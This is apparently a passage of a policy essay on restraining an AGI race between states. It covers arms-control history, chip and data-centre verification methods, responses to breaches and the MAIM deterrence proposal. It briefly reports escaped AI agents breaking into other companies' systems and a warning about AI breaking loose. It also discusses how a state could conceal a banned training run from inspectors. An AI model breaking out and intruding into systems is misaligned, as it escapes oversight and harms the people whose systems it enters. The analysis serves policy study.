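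Even imperfect inspection helps. Jervis points out that no inspector can guarantee what a government will want in ten years, but inspection can relieve immediate fears and give early warning. He also recommends breaking a large bargain into small steps, so that neither side loses much if the other cheats. A deal on AI could begin with a short pause or a modest limit on training. This method would fail at the last stage, because a state about to achieve a decisive advantage would have no further steps to lose by cheating.

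### What officials say about slowing down

When Cameron Stanley of the Pentagon rejected "unilateral disarmament" in September 2026, he conceded that the technology carries risks but said the American technology sector was ahead and would stay ahead, according to MeriTalk. That month Troy Meink, the secretary of the US Air Force, said that winning the AI race was probably among the most important things the United States had to do, for both military and economic reasons, and that the country could not lose it, according to a Politico report cited by the Hungarian newspaper Népszava. Senator Richard Blumenthal objected that an AI breaking loose and damaging other systems was as much a danger at the Pentagon as anywhere else.

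Stanley's phrase fits Bernie Sanders's bill, but it leaves out the joint pause with China that Sanders also wants. Jervis found the same omission in a 1903 British army memorandum about building a railway towards Seistan, near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. Its author compared the outcomes if only Britain built one, if only Russia did, and if both did, and concluded that Britain should build, without considering the case in which neither country did.

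Stanley may have left out mutual restraint because a pause that let China catch up would end American dominance, which he said the United States needed to focus on maintaining. The remarks by Stanley and Meink do not show whether the Pentagon wants safety or dominance, because a military that equates the two would say the same things.

Chinese officials have been more willing to talk about restraint, at least in general terms. In a 2021 position paper for the United Nations, China urged the major powers not to seek absolute military advantage through AI. At Davos in January 2025, Vice-Premier Ding Xuexiang compared AI safety to a car's brakes, without which a driver cannot accelerate with confidence. That comparison supports investing in safety more than slowing AI development. A country in second place also gives up little by condemning the pursuit of superiority, so these statements are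 weak evidence of what China would do if it took the lead.

### Agreements on how armies use AI

Governments have found it difficult to agree even on mild limits to the military use of AI. In February 2026, 85 countries attended a summit in Spain on responsible AI in the military domain. Only 35 endorsed its non-binding declaration, and neither the United States nor China was among them, as Asia Financial reported from a Reuters dispatch. The declaration's 20 principles included human responsibility for AI-powered weapons, clear chains of command, thorough testing, and sharing information about national oversight where national security allowed. The United States had supported a "blueprint for action" at the 2024 summit in Seoul, so its refusal in Spain was a step back.

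The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, said governments faced a "prisoner's dilemma" because they did not want to limit themselves more than their adversaries did. This may explain the American and Chinese refusals, but it cannot fully explain why fifty countries declined to sign, since most of them have no hope of building AGI. Delegates also blamed strained relations between the United States and Europe, and an adviser to the summit said some governments were uncomfortable with commitments more concrete than the earlier ones. The failure in Spain is therefore poor evidence about an AGI race.

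Nine months later the two absent powers reached an understanding of their own. Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said on CNBC that the presidents had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions" that AI makes, and that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*.

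The two halves of that sentence describe different rules. Requiring human involvement in every military decision would bar a drone from choosing its own target, while requiring it only for major actions would allow the drone to do so if a human had ordered the operation. Bessent later repeated the narrower version, that no major operation should be launched without a human being involved. TechRadar's *US government says Trump and Xi both believe humans should always be* notes that neither government has said which operations count as major or how anyone would monitor compliance.

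VOA reported that the understanding also appears in no written statement from the talks. The leaders could have written it down. After the same summit, Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin issued a joint declaration that a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought, according to News' *Trump, Xi agreed humans must stay in charge of AI military decisions* (2026). In 2024, Xi and President Biden agreed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, and both governments published that commitment. The Shenzhen understanding covers more weapons but is much less definite, and the public account of it comes mainly from one American official.

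CNBC asked Bessent how the United States could cooperate with China on this and still win the AI race. He answered that the two matters were "very different" (Frudd, 2026, *Bessent*). On the race, he said, "We must stay ahead." He blamed Chinese models for AI-based attacks and said the best defence was for American laboratories to stay at the frontier. That same week, the Commerce Department tightened its limits on China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in foreign data centres.

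The Shenzhen understanding limits only the use of AI, so Bessent is right that it does not slow the race. His claim that the rule had "nothing to do with competition" is harder to accept. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a think tank in Washington, told VOA that the PLA wants AI so that it can make decisions faster than its enemies. Requiring a human to approve each step slows those decisions. The closer the two militaries are in speed, the more each would gain in a war by leaving the human out, or by having an officer approve whatever the machine recommends. Liao warned that commanders could come to rely on machines in this way if governments set no clear limits.

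His account of American defence illustrates the security dilemma. Washington sees its frontier models as protection against Chinese attacks, but the same models could be used to attack China, and Beijing cannot be sure that they won't be. Jervis describes US secretary of state Dean Acheson assuring senators in 1949 that only a country planning aggression had reason to fear the NATO treaty. Officials who think this way read the other side's alarm as proof of bad intentions and feel justified in building more.

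### Two weapons that armed forces accepted limits on

Militaries do not always race, since governments have managed to limit weapons that their armed forces valued. In February 1922 the United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy agreed to limit battleships in the Washington Naval Treaty. They scrapped dozens of them, including many still under construction, and largely stopped building new ones for ten years. Japan accepted a battle fleet only three-fifths the size of the American one.

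Japan agreed to be weaker because the treaty still left it secure. The United States promised not to fortify its Pacific islands, apart from Hawaii, so an American fleet would have had to cross the ocean without strong bases. Jervis adds that until 1930 Japan could build as many cruisers, destroyers and submarines as it liked to wear that fleet down on the way. A Japanese diplomat later described the aim as a navy with "a strength insufficient for attack and adequate for defense". The Americans avoided an expensive building programme that Congress did not want to fund.

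Compliance was also fairly easy to check. A battleship took years to build in a shipyard that foreign attachés could watch, so a cheat could not have gained a decisive lead quickly. In the game's terms, D was low and the rival's restraint was visible. Even so, the navies moved much of their competition into cruisers, which the treaty limited in size but not in number. The agreement lasted until Japan's government decided to expand. Japan gave notice in 1934 and left at the end of 1936.

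The treaty also shows that a government can accept limits its military opposes. Many Japanese admirals disliked the 1922 ratio, and Jervis notes that they objected strongly when civilian leaders accepted limits on lighter ships in 1930. People who argue about what a military should do can therefore overlook the government that commands it. But the Japanese admirals' influence later grew, and the limits did not survive it.

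At least one military power has given up a type of weapon on its own, without any treaty. On 25 November 1969 President Nixon renounced the use of biological weapons, ordered US stocks destroyed and restricted research to defence. He did not wait for the Soviet Union to do the same, and no inspectors could have confirmed it if the Soviets had.

Nixon could do this safely because the weapons added little to American security. Germs act slowly and can spread back to the army that released them, and the United States could already answer a biological attack with nuclear weapons. Much poorer countries could also afford biological weapons, so a strong state had an interest in making them disreputable. V and D were both small, and holding back was worthwhile even without trust in Moscow.

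The Soviet Union joined the Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972, then violated it by secretly expanding its weapons programme until it employed tens of thousands of people. The West learned the programme's scale only after a senior scientist defected in 1989. The United States had been at a disadvantage under the broken agreement for more than fifteen years, but it survived because its nuclear deterrent did not depend on matching Soviet biological weapons.

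These cases refute the general claim that militaries will race "regardless", but they give less hope for restraint on AGI. In both, a state that held back could survive if its rival cheated, and officials such as Meink believe this would not be true of AI. A limit on AI that preserved an American lead would resemble the battleship ratio, and China would presumably ask for something in return, as Japan did. Assurances about the safety of China's nuclear forces might be enough.

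Unilateral restraint like Nixon's would instead require judging that AGI is a poor weapon because its owner cannot control it. The Pentagon could reach that conclusion from its own experience. A commander who cannot predict what a system will do has a military reason to refuse it, whatever he thinks of the risk to humanity, though he might still want to keep building in the hope that the next version would be more reliable.

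## Checking whether a state's own programme complies

In the two-state game, a government that expects a large loss from catastrophe should hold back only if it is at least two-thirds sure that its rival is holding back too. It is harder to be that sure about a state than about a company. The police can search a company's building, but they answer to the government, so foreign inspectors can enter its military sites only with its permission. The government can also classify the work and spend billions on hiding it without having to show a profit. Its defence ministry can ask the planning office and the grid operator to help keep a data centre secret, while a company would have to deceive them.

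### Why an honest state may refuse inspectors

A state could remove its rivals' fear of secret cheating, the usual explanation for arms races, by letting inspectors go anywhere at any time. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that states seldom do so because inspectors see more than the weapons they came to count. Inspectors may learn where a base is weak or what else it holds, which their government could use in a war.

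An agreement must therefore meet two requirements. The first, which Coe and Vaynman call the transparency requirement, is that inspectors must be likely enough to catch cheating to deter the inspected state from trying it. The second, the security requirement, is that inspectors must not learn so much that their own government would rather attack or build up its forces than keep the agreement. If spies and satellites already make detection likely enough, the states can do without inspectors, as the naval powers did in 1922. Otherwise, a deal is possible only if some level of openness both deters cheating and is safe.

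In an invented example, the United States inspects China, and everything they dispute is worth 10 to the two of them together. An arms race would waste 2 of this and leave the United States with 5 and China with 3. China could start a secret project, which would reduce its payoff by 0.1 and have a 20 per cent chance of succeeding before the next inspection. If it succeeded, China could insist on 9. Both states value a payoff in the next period at nine-tenths of the same payoff now.

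Cheating is then worth 0.9 × 0.2 × (9 − 3) − 0.1, or 0.98, to China. To discourage it, the United States can offer China up to 2, the amount the agreement saves. China loses this reward if the project succeeds, which reveals the new weapon, or if inspectors find the project first. If the inspectors' chance of finding it is p, China's expected loss is 0.9 × (0.2 + 0.8p) × 2, which exceeds 0.98 when p is above 43 per cent.

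The calculation changes if inspections also help the United States to win a conflict. If they shift 0.5 from China's payoff in a conflict to the American one, p must reach 49 per cent, because a stronger United States will concede less. If they shift 1, no deal is possible, however good the inspectors are. Once the American payoff exceeds about 5.9, no division of the 10 would satisfy both the United States, which could exploit what it had learned, and China, which could expel the inspectors and build openly.

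In Coe and Vaynman's model, if inspections gave away no military secrets, some level of inspection would always be enough, however tempting it was to cheat. This is encouraging for AGI, where the reward for cheating could be enormous, but it assumes that inspectors with enough access are certain to find a breach, which nobody can yet promise for software. The model has only one state that might arm, but Coe and Vaynman show in an online appendix that the main results also hold when both states might, as they could during a pause.

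Iraq shows how a state can look guilty after it has stopped a banned programme. It had suspended its work on weapons of mass destruction by 1996 but went on obstructing the most intrusive inspections. Inspectors needed to enter Saddam Hussein's palaces, which were large enough to hide a weapons programme, and to question the office that had concealed earlier programmes. But Saddam lived in the palaces, the same office guarded him, and the CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams while the United States was trying to overthrow him. American officials took the obstruction as evidence of hidden weapons, and the United States invaded in 2003. Similarly, a defence ministry that keeps foreigners out of a data centre might be hiding a banned training run, or it might only be protecting other secrets in the building.

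A state that refuses inspections might also be hiding weakness. Between the world wars, Britain opposed inspections partly because they would have revealed how far its stocks of war material had run down, and France might then have doubted Britain's promise to defend it. A state that had fallen behind in AI could refuse inspectors for the same reason.

### The case of a military data centre

According to Coe and Vaynman, the trade-off is worst when the banned item is small, quick to produce or similar to something permitted, and when the site holds other secrets. A military data centre has all these problems. Operators could start or stop a banned training run in minutes, on the same chips they use for permitted work, so an occasional visit would be weak evidence of compliance. The military might also use the same hall to analyse satellite images, plan air strikes or store hacking tools.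 Inspecting a data centre also carries a risk that inspecting missiles does not, because an inspector could copy the model's weights and leave with the whole model.

A government could ease the problem by training large models at a site that does nothing else. The United States and the Soviet Union found a similar solution for their 1987 treaty on medium-range missiles. In the early 1980s the Americans proposed inspections at any time and in any place, then realized that they could not accept Soviet inspectors in their most sensitive factories. They later proposed access to a single production plant, with a sensor that would show whether a missile leaving it was of the banned type without revealing the design of the others. Soviet leaders came to think that their military objected more to hide waste and incompetence than to protect the country. A government should therefore not assume that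 everything its defence ministry wants to hide is vital to security.

The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran instead provided for close monitoring of reactors and centrifuge plants but not of the military bases where Iran had reportedly tested explosives for a bomb. This gap mattered less than it seems because a bomb also needs nuclear material, and inspectors were watching the plants that could make it. An AI agreement could leave out a military data centre on the same principle, but only if inspectors knew where the chips were going.

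### Technology with too many uses

In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) examine 24 technologies that states have used for weapons and ask why some were easier to limit than others. They consider how easily an observer can tell military from civilian uses, and how widely armed forces and the economy use the technology. Inspectors have to look more closely when the uses look alike, and close inspection exposes more secrets when the technology is widely used.

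| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Military and civilian uses look different** | Long-range missiles after 1970: best prospects for agreement | Warships and aircraft: states rely on their own intelligence or restrict inspections |
| **They look alike** | Nuclear technology: states accept intrusive inspections | Drones, cyber weapons and satellites since 1970: agreements nearly always fail |

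Vaynman and Volpe put AI in the last group, which they call the "dead zone", and expect the obstacles to controlling it to be insurmountable. They suggest that states restrict behaviour instead, because others can observe it without inspecting what a state owns. But limits on use do not slow development, and they allow a response only after the harm is done, which could be too late with AGI.

Their conclusion is too pessimistic for one kind of rule. If an agreement capped all large training runs, an inspector who found a run above the cap would not need to determine whether it was military. Coe and Vaynman note that the powers between the world wars could similarly have banned all motor vehicles, which would have been easy to check but would have badly damaged the civilian economy. People who support a pause already accept the equivalent sacrifice for AI, which is to go without better civilian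 models for a time.

Inspectors enforcing a general cap could still see other secrets, but frontier training is more like nuclear technology than drones in this respect, because it takes place at a small number of very expensive sites. This will be less true if developers learn to spread a single run across many smaller sites.

### Six ways to check what chips are doing

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides the problem in two. A state would first declare its large data centres and what it uses them for. Inspectors would then have to confirm that the declared work was real and within the rules, and that the state had no undeclared work at those sites or at hidden ones. The paper describes six methods, or "layers", each of which could in principle cover the whole task.

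| Method | What it observes | What secrecy it costs the inspected state | Readiness in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features inside AI chips | The code and data that each chip processes | Little if the features work, but a flaw could expose models and data | Some chips have basic versions, probably not secure enough |
| Network taps | Data passing between chips | Possible spying or sabotage through the device, and less use of encryption | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
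| Power meters and other sensors | Electricity use, heat and electromagnetic signals | Readings reveal little, but inspectors also need protected access to code and data | Technical problems remain, and trusted computers are needed for the analysis |
| Whistleblower programmes | What employees know | Employees may reveal more than the breach | Could begin with little preparation |
| Interviews with staff | The same, including inconsistencies between accounts | Questions may stray beyond the agreement | Could begin with little preparation |
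| National intelligence | Communications, computer systems and human sources | No agreed limit | In use already |

The chip-based method relies on "secure boot", which lets a chip run only approved system software. That software would keep a signed record of each job. A protected part of the chip could then test a model and report only whether it passed. Britain's AI Security Institute has piloted confidential testing with Anthropic. But a state has little reason to trust chips that its rival designed or made, and chip security features have often failed. In 2020 a graduate student with a laptop broke a certified security module from Intel. Baker and colleagues calculate that if the security of 4 million Nvidia H100 chips proved inadequate, replacing them would cost $120 billion.

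Taps and sensors are separate from the chips, so engineers from both sides can examine them and add many of them to existing chips. If a data centre uses more electricity than its declared work requires, its chips may be doing something else. To check the declarations, inspectors would repeat random samples of the work in a "trusted cluster", where the inspecting state supplies and guards the computers and the inspected state controls what information leaves. These measurements have margins of error that could conceal a small run. Precise checks might also require a device for every chip, or millions in all.

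The three methods that rely on people assume that a large group cannot keep a secret for long. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4, and Google listed 1,254 to its first Gemini models. But a military could choose a smaller team, vet its members and keep them under surveillance. Baker and colleagues also expect AI to reduce the number of people a project needs.

The paper describes the six methods as largely independent. This is fair for technical failures, since a flaw in a chip does not affect a power meter. But a government that closed a military site would stop the taps, sensors and interviews there together. Intelligence agencies could still work without its consent. Chipmakers could also lock chips before delivery so that they ran only permitted work, but a general staff would be reluctant to depend in wartime on computers that a foreign power might be able to disable.

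All this applies to computing that occupies thousands of chips for months, so the methods might miss the small models that guide drones.

### What inspectors could do now

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) examines how the United States and China could check each other's compliance, and assumes that the cheat would be a state with ample resources. Inspectors would first locate each country's AI chips, then show that those chips were not training a large model. If the agreement also required safety tests, inspectors would have to confirm that the tested model was the one the state actually used.

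| Mechanism | What it observes | What secrecy it costs the inspected state | When it could be ready |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspectors and cameras | How many chips a site has and whether any leave | Foreigners enter the site | At once |
| Location signals from chips | Roughly where a chip is, judged by how fast it answers distant servers | Its general location | After work on chip security |
| Slow connections between groups of chips | Whether the groups could train a large model together | Physical access, but no access to code | After minor changes to existing technology |
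| A secure processor beside each chip | Whether the chip's memory matches the declared work | Little, if the device leaks nothing | One version in under two years, then fitted to existing chips |
| Repeating declared work in a shared data centre | Whether the declarations are true | Code and data enter a building that both sides must trust | After years of preparation |
| Model tests inside a protected part of a chip | How the declared model behaves | Little, if the protection holds | Basic versions soon, though perhaps not secure against a state |

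Scher and Thiergart propose tracking chips rather than searching for secret data centres, because few companies make advanced chips and a state can divide a training run among many buildings. They warn that most of their mechanisms need years of research.

Slow connections look especially suitable for a military. In one version, 128 chips have fast links to one another but only a slow link to the outside. The slow link can carry text, but not the much larger quantities of data that chips exchange when they train a large model together. A defence ministry could therefore keep using its existing models without showing inspectors any code or any of its officers' questions, though it would still have to let inspectors in to examine the equipment.

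More access can often make up for a technical method that is not ready. Scher and Thiergart are hopeful because two governments that wanted an agreement could start with inspectors and cameras. But the methods available now reveal the most information, so they do worst on the security requirement. Companies might accept them at commercial data centres, but military sites would probably stay closed until less intrusive devices existed. If engineers had started on the secure processor when the report appeared in November 2024, it could have been ready to install by the end of 2026. In 2025, Baker and colleagues wrote that many verification technologies had still to be built or tested against determined attack.

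### How large a secret training run would be

Nvidia rates the H100 at about 10^15 operations a second and 700 watts. In practice a training run might achieve 40 per cent of that speed, and servers and cooling roughly double the power. A 100-day run would then need the following.

| Operations | H100 chips | Power | What might reveal it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | 290 | 0.4 megawatts | Chip records, insiders |
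| 10^25 (the threshold in the Sanders bill) | 2,900 | 4 megawatts | Chip records, insiders |
| 10^26 | 29,000 | 40 megawatts | Chip and electricity records, insiders, perhaps satellites |
| 10^27 | 290,000 | 400 megawatts | All of these, including satellites |

The run under the classified contract imagined earlier is the largest of these, at ten times the pact's limit of 10^26 operations. It would use as much electricity as a medium-sized power station produces, and its 290,000 chips alone would cost nearly $9 billion at $30,000 each. Satellites would probably notice the site's power lines and cooling equipment, but an analyst might take it for a commercial data centre. Baker and colleagues treat satellite images only as a supplement to their six methods. Records of where the chips had gone would be more useful, particularly if the buyer had declared none of them. Newer chips do more work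 per watt, so a state using them would need a smaller site.

A lower limit is much harder to check. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, proposes a ban on training runs above 10^24 operations, about a quarter of what the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 required. The chips for a run just above that limit would fit in one room. The agreement would therefore prohibit anyone from keeping more computing power outside monitored sites than 16 H100 chips provide. On the assumptions above, 16 chips would take about five years to perform 10^24 operations, so the rule would work if everyone obeyed it. But inspectors would have to account for almost every powerful server that an army owned, including those at its most secret bases.

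Better algorithms reduce the computation needed to reach a given level of ability. If the computation needed halved every eight months, a model that needs 290,000 chips today would need about 36,000 in two years and 4,500 in four. Its power demand would fall from 400 megawatts to 50 and then to 6, which is no more than many factories use. A limit of 10^26 operations would be as easy to check as before, but a military could stay within it and still build a model as capable as those the limit was meant to prevent.

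Governments could respond by lowering the limit, but this would require more intrusive inspections. Scher and colleagues would also restrict research on better algorithms, which is hard to detect because it needs few chips. Baker and colleagues doubt that anyone can hold back a particular capability indefinitely, and see verification as a way to gain time for defences.

### The Soviet biological weapons programme

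The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 prohibited states from developing, making or keeping biological weapons, but it did not set out how to check that they complied. It allowed work with dangerous germs for peaceful and protective purposes, so whether a laboratory was legal depended largely on the purpose of its work. The treaty created no inspectorate and did not require states to declare their laboratories. A state that suspected a breach could complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. The United States, which had renounced its own biological weapons in 1969, accepted these terms.

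Soon afterwards the Soviet government set up Biopreparat, an organization that officially developed medicines and vaccines, and used it to expand the weapons programme. Other work continued in closed military laboratories. In April 1979 anthrax escaped from one such laboratory in the city of Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. American intelligence agencies suspected a weapons plant, but some independent scientists found the Soviet account plausible, and no outsider had the right to inspect the site.

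Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, revealed the scale of the Soviet biological weapons programme when he defected in 1989. American and British experts visited several sites in January 1991, but their hosts still denied that the work was offensive. President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged in 1992 that the military had caused the Sverdlovsk outbreak.

Diplomats later spent years drafting an inspection system for the convention. The United States rejected the draft in 2001, arguing that it would not catch cheats and would put defence and commercial secrets at risk. In Coe and Vaynman's terms, the United States thought the draft met neither the transparency nor the security requirement. Modern biotechnology is in the same "dead zone" as AI, and the convention is the only agreement Vaynman and Volpe found there.

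A frontier AI programme would in one respect be harder to hide than a biological weapons programme, because a large training run needs chips that only a few factories in the world can make. A weapons laboratory can grow germs from a tiny sample with equipment that vaccine makers also use. Inspectors who tracked AI chips would have a kind of evidence that nobody had about Biopreparat, at least until better algorithms made small numbers of chips sufficient.

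The Soviet case is discouraging for methods that depend on people talking. The programme had a huge staff, but many of them knew only their own part of the work, and its full extent stayed secret for some fifteen years. If AGI gave its owner a decisive advantage, even one year of such secrecy might be too long.

An accident could expose a secret AI programme sooner than the Sverdlovsk anthrax leak exposed the Soviet biological weapons programme. Escaped AI agents might break into computers abroad and leave traces there, as OpenAI's agents broke into other companies' systems in July 2026. But the government responsible could deny that the agents were its own, and foreign investigators would have to prove otherwise without access to the data centre the agents came from.

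## Answering a breach by a state

Suppose investigators trace the agents to a government's data centre and prove that the government trained a model it had promised not to train. Only other governments could respond, whereas a company would face a regulator, a court and eventually the police. The International Court of Justice can hear a dispute only if both states accept its jurisdiction, and the United States and China can each veto any action by the UN Security Council. A treaty between them will therefore last only as long as each prefers keeping it to breaking it, which depends largely on how the other would respond to a breach.

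### Why a promise about AGI is hard to believe

*Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995) argues that because war is costly, two states should always be able to find a settlement that both prefer to fighting. It gives two main reasons why rational leaders may still fail to settle. They may hide or exaggerate their strength to get better terms. They may also face a commitment problem, in which a state cannot credibly promise to keep a bargain that it will later have the power and the motive to break. This problem can arise even when each side understands the other perfectly and neither wants a war.

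Fearon imagines two gunslingers. Each would most like to shoot the other in the back, but both would rather live in peace than fight a duel. Without a sheriff, neither can rely on the other's promise to leave him alone. People who deal with each other repeatedly often keep their word because the other side can retaliate next time, but a gunslinger who has been killed cannot.

The commitment problem can also arise when one state is growing stronger. Suppose two states are dividing something worth 1 a year, and each values a payoff next year at nine-tenths of the same payoff now. Holding all of it forever is then worth 10 today. If they fight now, each has an even chance of winning everything. But state A will finish building AGI next year, and would then be certain to win.

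If state B fights now, it can expect 5 minus the cost of the war. If it waits, the most A can give it is everything this year, which is worth 1, because from next year A can take it all. So B does better by attacking if the war would cost it less than 4. Both states would be better off if A gave B half forever, but nothing would hold A to that promise next year. As Fearon points out, a declining state attacks because it fears the peace it will have to accept later, so B can reason this way without fearing an invasion.

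German leaders had such a fear in 1914, when Russia's army was growing quickly. Russia might have promised not to use its new strength in the Balkans, but Fearon thinks such a promise would have been too obviously unenforceable to be worth offering. He claims only that this fear made German leaders more willing to risk war, not that it caused the war by itself.

*Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, a post on LessWrong, applies the argument to superintelligence. A state that breaks a treaty normally risks losing trade and allies, but a state with a decisive advantage could ignore these penalties. The post gives a state that builds superintelligence alone a more than 50 per cent chance of gaining such an advantage. It suggests that promises might be more believable if better lie detection could show whether leaders mean to keep a treaty, or if a superintelligence could be built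 to refuse to help its owner overpower other countries.

Lie detection would not solve Fearon's problem, because a leader who sincerely makes a promise today may still have a reason to break it after winning. A superintelligence that refused to help break that promise would be a better safeguard, since it would still constrain the state after its victory. But other governments would have to inspect the model and be sure that its owner could not retrain it.

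Powell (2006) argues that disputes over indivisible prizes are commitment problems too. On this view, the main difficulty is still commitment, even if two states cannot share first place. They could draw lots for it, for example, but nothing would make the loser accept the result.

Fearon himself doubts that building AGI would protect a violator from punishment. In his chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), he argues that AGI is unlikely to let a state destroy a well-prepared rival's nuclear forces or block every retaliatory missile. The attacker could not test such a complicated operation under real conditions, and the defender could use decoys, move its weapons unpredictably and keep its command systems off networks. But Karl Mueller argues in the same collection that stability depends on what leaders believe.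 A government that expects to become defenceless next year has a reason to attack this year, even if it is mistaken.

### Five responses and the time they take

A response can prevent a violator from gaining an advantage only if it works quickly enough. If a banned training run takes 100 days and spies discover it on day 40, other states have 60 days to respond before it finishes, plus however long the violator needs to turn the model into military or economic power.

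| Response | Who can use it | Does it work before the violator gains its advantage? | Risk of escalation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resuming one's own programme | A state with enough chips and experts, which today means mainly the United States and China | Only if the state is close enough to catch up | Little immediate risk of war, but the race restarts |
| Sanctions | Large economies, preferably acting together | Seldom, because they take months or years to hurt | Moderate, since the target can retaliate economically |
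| Denying chips | The few countries that control the supply chain | Yes if they act early, but installed chips keep running | Moderate, and higher if it leads to a crisis over Taiwan |
| Sabotage | States with capable intelligence and cyber forces | Yes, if they know the target and have prepared access | High if the target identifies the attacker |
| Military force | States that can reach the site with missiles or aircraft | Yes, if they know which sites to hit | Very high, and potentially nuclear between the great powers |

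Resuming the race is the most believable threat because a state that finds its rival racing would want to race anyway. In the two-state game with an expected catastrophe loss of 5, each state gets 1 from mutual restraint, 2 from racing alone and −4 from a mutual race. Cheating is then not worthwhile if the rival has more than a one-in-six chance of catching up in time. If the expected loss is only 2, the three payoffs become 1, 5 and −1, and that chance must exceed two-thirds to deter cheating. The threat therefore works best between states that both fear the race itself.

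A government could keep this threat strong by maintaining its research teams and data centres during a pause, but it would do the same if it planned to cheat.

Sanctions are safer but slower. The UN Security Council imposed several rounds on Iran over its nuclear programme, and lifted most of them after Iran accepted limits in 2015. It also imposed sanctions on North Korea after the country's first nuclear test in 2006, but North Korea kept its weapons. Sanctions on either of the leading AI powers, the United States and China, would be harder to sustain, because the target could veto UN measures and impose penalties of its own. In 2025 China answered American tariffs by restricting exports of rare-earth metals that many manufacturers need.

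The United States and its partners can withhold AI chips from China, but China has no comparable control over America's supply. It could threaten production in Taiwan, though that could start a war. Export controls are also less useful as a punishment if they are already in place before a breach. Washington already denies China many advanced chips, so China would have less to lose by breaking an AI agreement. The controls still reduce the number of chips China could use for a secret training run, and the United States could offer to relax them as a reward for compliance.

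Sabotage can work faster. The United States and Israel reportedly built Stuxnet, the malicious software that destroyed many of Iran's centrifuges around 2010. But Iran replaced the machines and continued enriching uranium. An AI developer that keeps copies of a partly trained model at several sites could also recover from an attack, perhaps much faster than Iran did.

A government may also be unsure who attacked it. Mueller notes that this weakens deterrence by punishment, because a government cannot credibly threaten to retaliate against an attacker it may never identify. It might also blame the wrong country or mistake an ordinary failure for sabotage.

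In June 2025 Israel bombed Iranian nuclear sites, and American aircraft joined nine days later. Iran had no nuclear weapons to respond with. Attacking an American or Chinese data centre would be far riskier, even if it killed few people, because the victim could not rule out that its missile bases were next.

### Mutual assured AI malfunction

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that the threat of such attacks could keep the peace. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research group, and Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google. Wang ran the AI data company Scale AI at the time. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* calls their idea probably the most widely discussed answer to the danger of conflict during the race. The argument has four premises and a conclusion:

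1. A state that tries to build superintelligence endangers its rivals whether it loses control of the system or uses it to dominate them.
2. Its rivals will notice the attempt before it succeeds.
3. They can stop it by corrupting the training run, attacking the computers through a network, or bombing the data centres.
4. They would rather do this, and risk a war, than let the attempt succeed.
5. Since every state knows this, none will try.

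Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang call this situation "mutual assured AI malfunction", or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction that deters nuclear war. To make it more stable, they recommend that states tell rivals in advance which actions would bring which responses, build data centres far from cities, and make them more transparent to other states. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum distinguish MAIM from a race, even though each state tries to hold back its rival, because both would slow down as a result.

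MAIM differs from nuclear deterrence because it requires a government to strike before it has suffered any harm, based on a judgement about unfinished software. A nuclear power can wait until missiles hit it and then retaliate, so it does not need to know what its rival's scientists have recently been doing.

RAND, an American research organization, published an early critique, *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025). It argues that computing may be too dispersed for sabotage to stop a project, and that states may see too little of a rival's progress to know when to act.

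Sabotage can still delay a developer that disperses its computing, although it is less decisive. Suppose a developer spreads a 100-day run evenly across ten sites, and each attack has an 80 per cent chance of disabling its target. The chance of disabling all ten is only about 11 per cent. But if the attacks disable eight, the remaining two would need 500 days to do the whole run from the start. That delay may be enough for an attacker that wants time to negotiate. This argument for MAIM becomes weaker as algorithms improve, because a few surviving sites could then provide enough computing.

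Poor visibility is a more serious problem, since satellites can show the size of a data centre but not how capable its models are. Suppose that 10 out of 200 large AI projects are real attempts at superintelligence, and that spies identify nine of them but also wrongly suspect 19 of the 190 harmless projects. If a state attacked all 28 suspected projects, about two-thirds of its targets would be ordinary data centres. If it waited until it was certain, it might act too late.

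Governments could reduce these errors by sharing information, but they often have reasons not to. Fearon describes how Russia underestimated Japan before their 1904 war. Japan could not have corrected the mistake by explaining how it planned to win, because that would have helped Russia prepare. A state with an AI breakthrough would face the same difficulty, since revealing enough to be believed might let its rival copy or sabotage the work.

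In her chapter of the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Sarah Kreps argues that the greatest danger is a long period of uncertainty before AGI arrives, so a faster and more open race might be safer. Miles Brundage disagrees in the next chapter, because competing on speed already leads companies to neglect safety and security. Openness would help with the uncertainty that worries Kreps, but it is hard to see why states would become more open while racing faster.

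MAIM could also weaken itself over time. Mueller lists three ways to discourage attacks on AGI projects: protect them so that attacks fail, threaten retaliation, or reassure and reward the potential attacker. Protection includes strengthening data centres, hiding them, and preparing to recover quickly. A peaceful government has good reason to take these protective steps, but the same steps make a cheating government harder to stop. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn that if projects became highly resistant to hacking and other sabotage, deterrence would depend on the threat of missile attacks, which would be dangerously unstable.

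Successful sabotage would also leave the attacker ahead. If China disabled America's largest data centres, it could finish its own superintelligence while the Americans rebuilt. Washington would therefore have a reason to attack first. In Fearon's model, no peaceful settlement is self-enforcing when the advantage of striking first exceeds the combined costs of war. Suppose a state has a 70 per cent chance of winning if it attacks first and a 30 per cent chance if its rival does. War is then unavoidable if its combined cost to the two sides is less than 40 per cent of the value of what they are fighting over. Nuclear war would cost far more than that, but two governments might expect a limited exchange of cyberattacks to cost them little.

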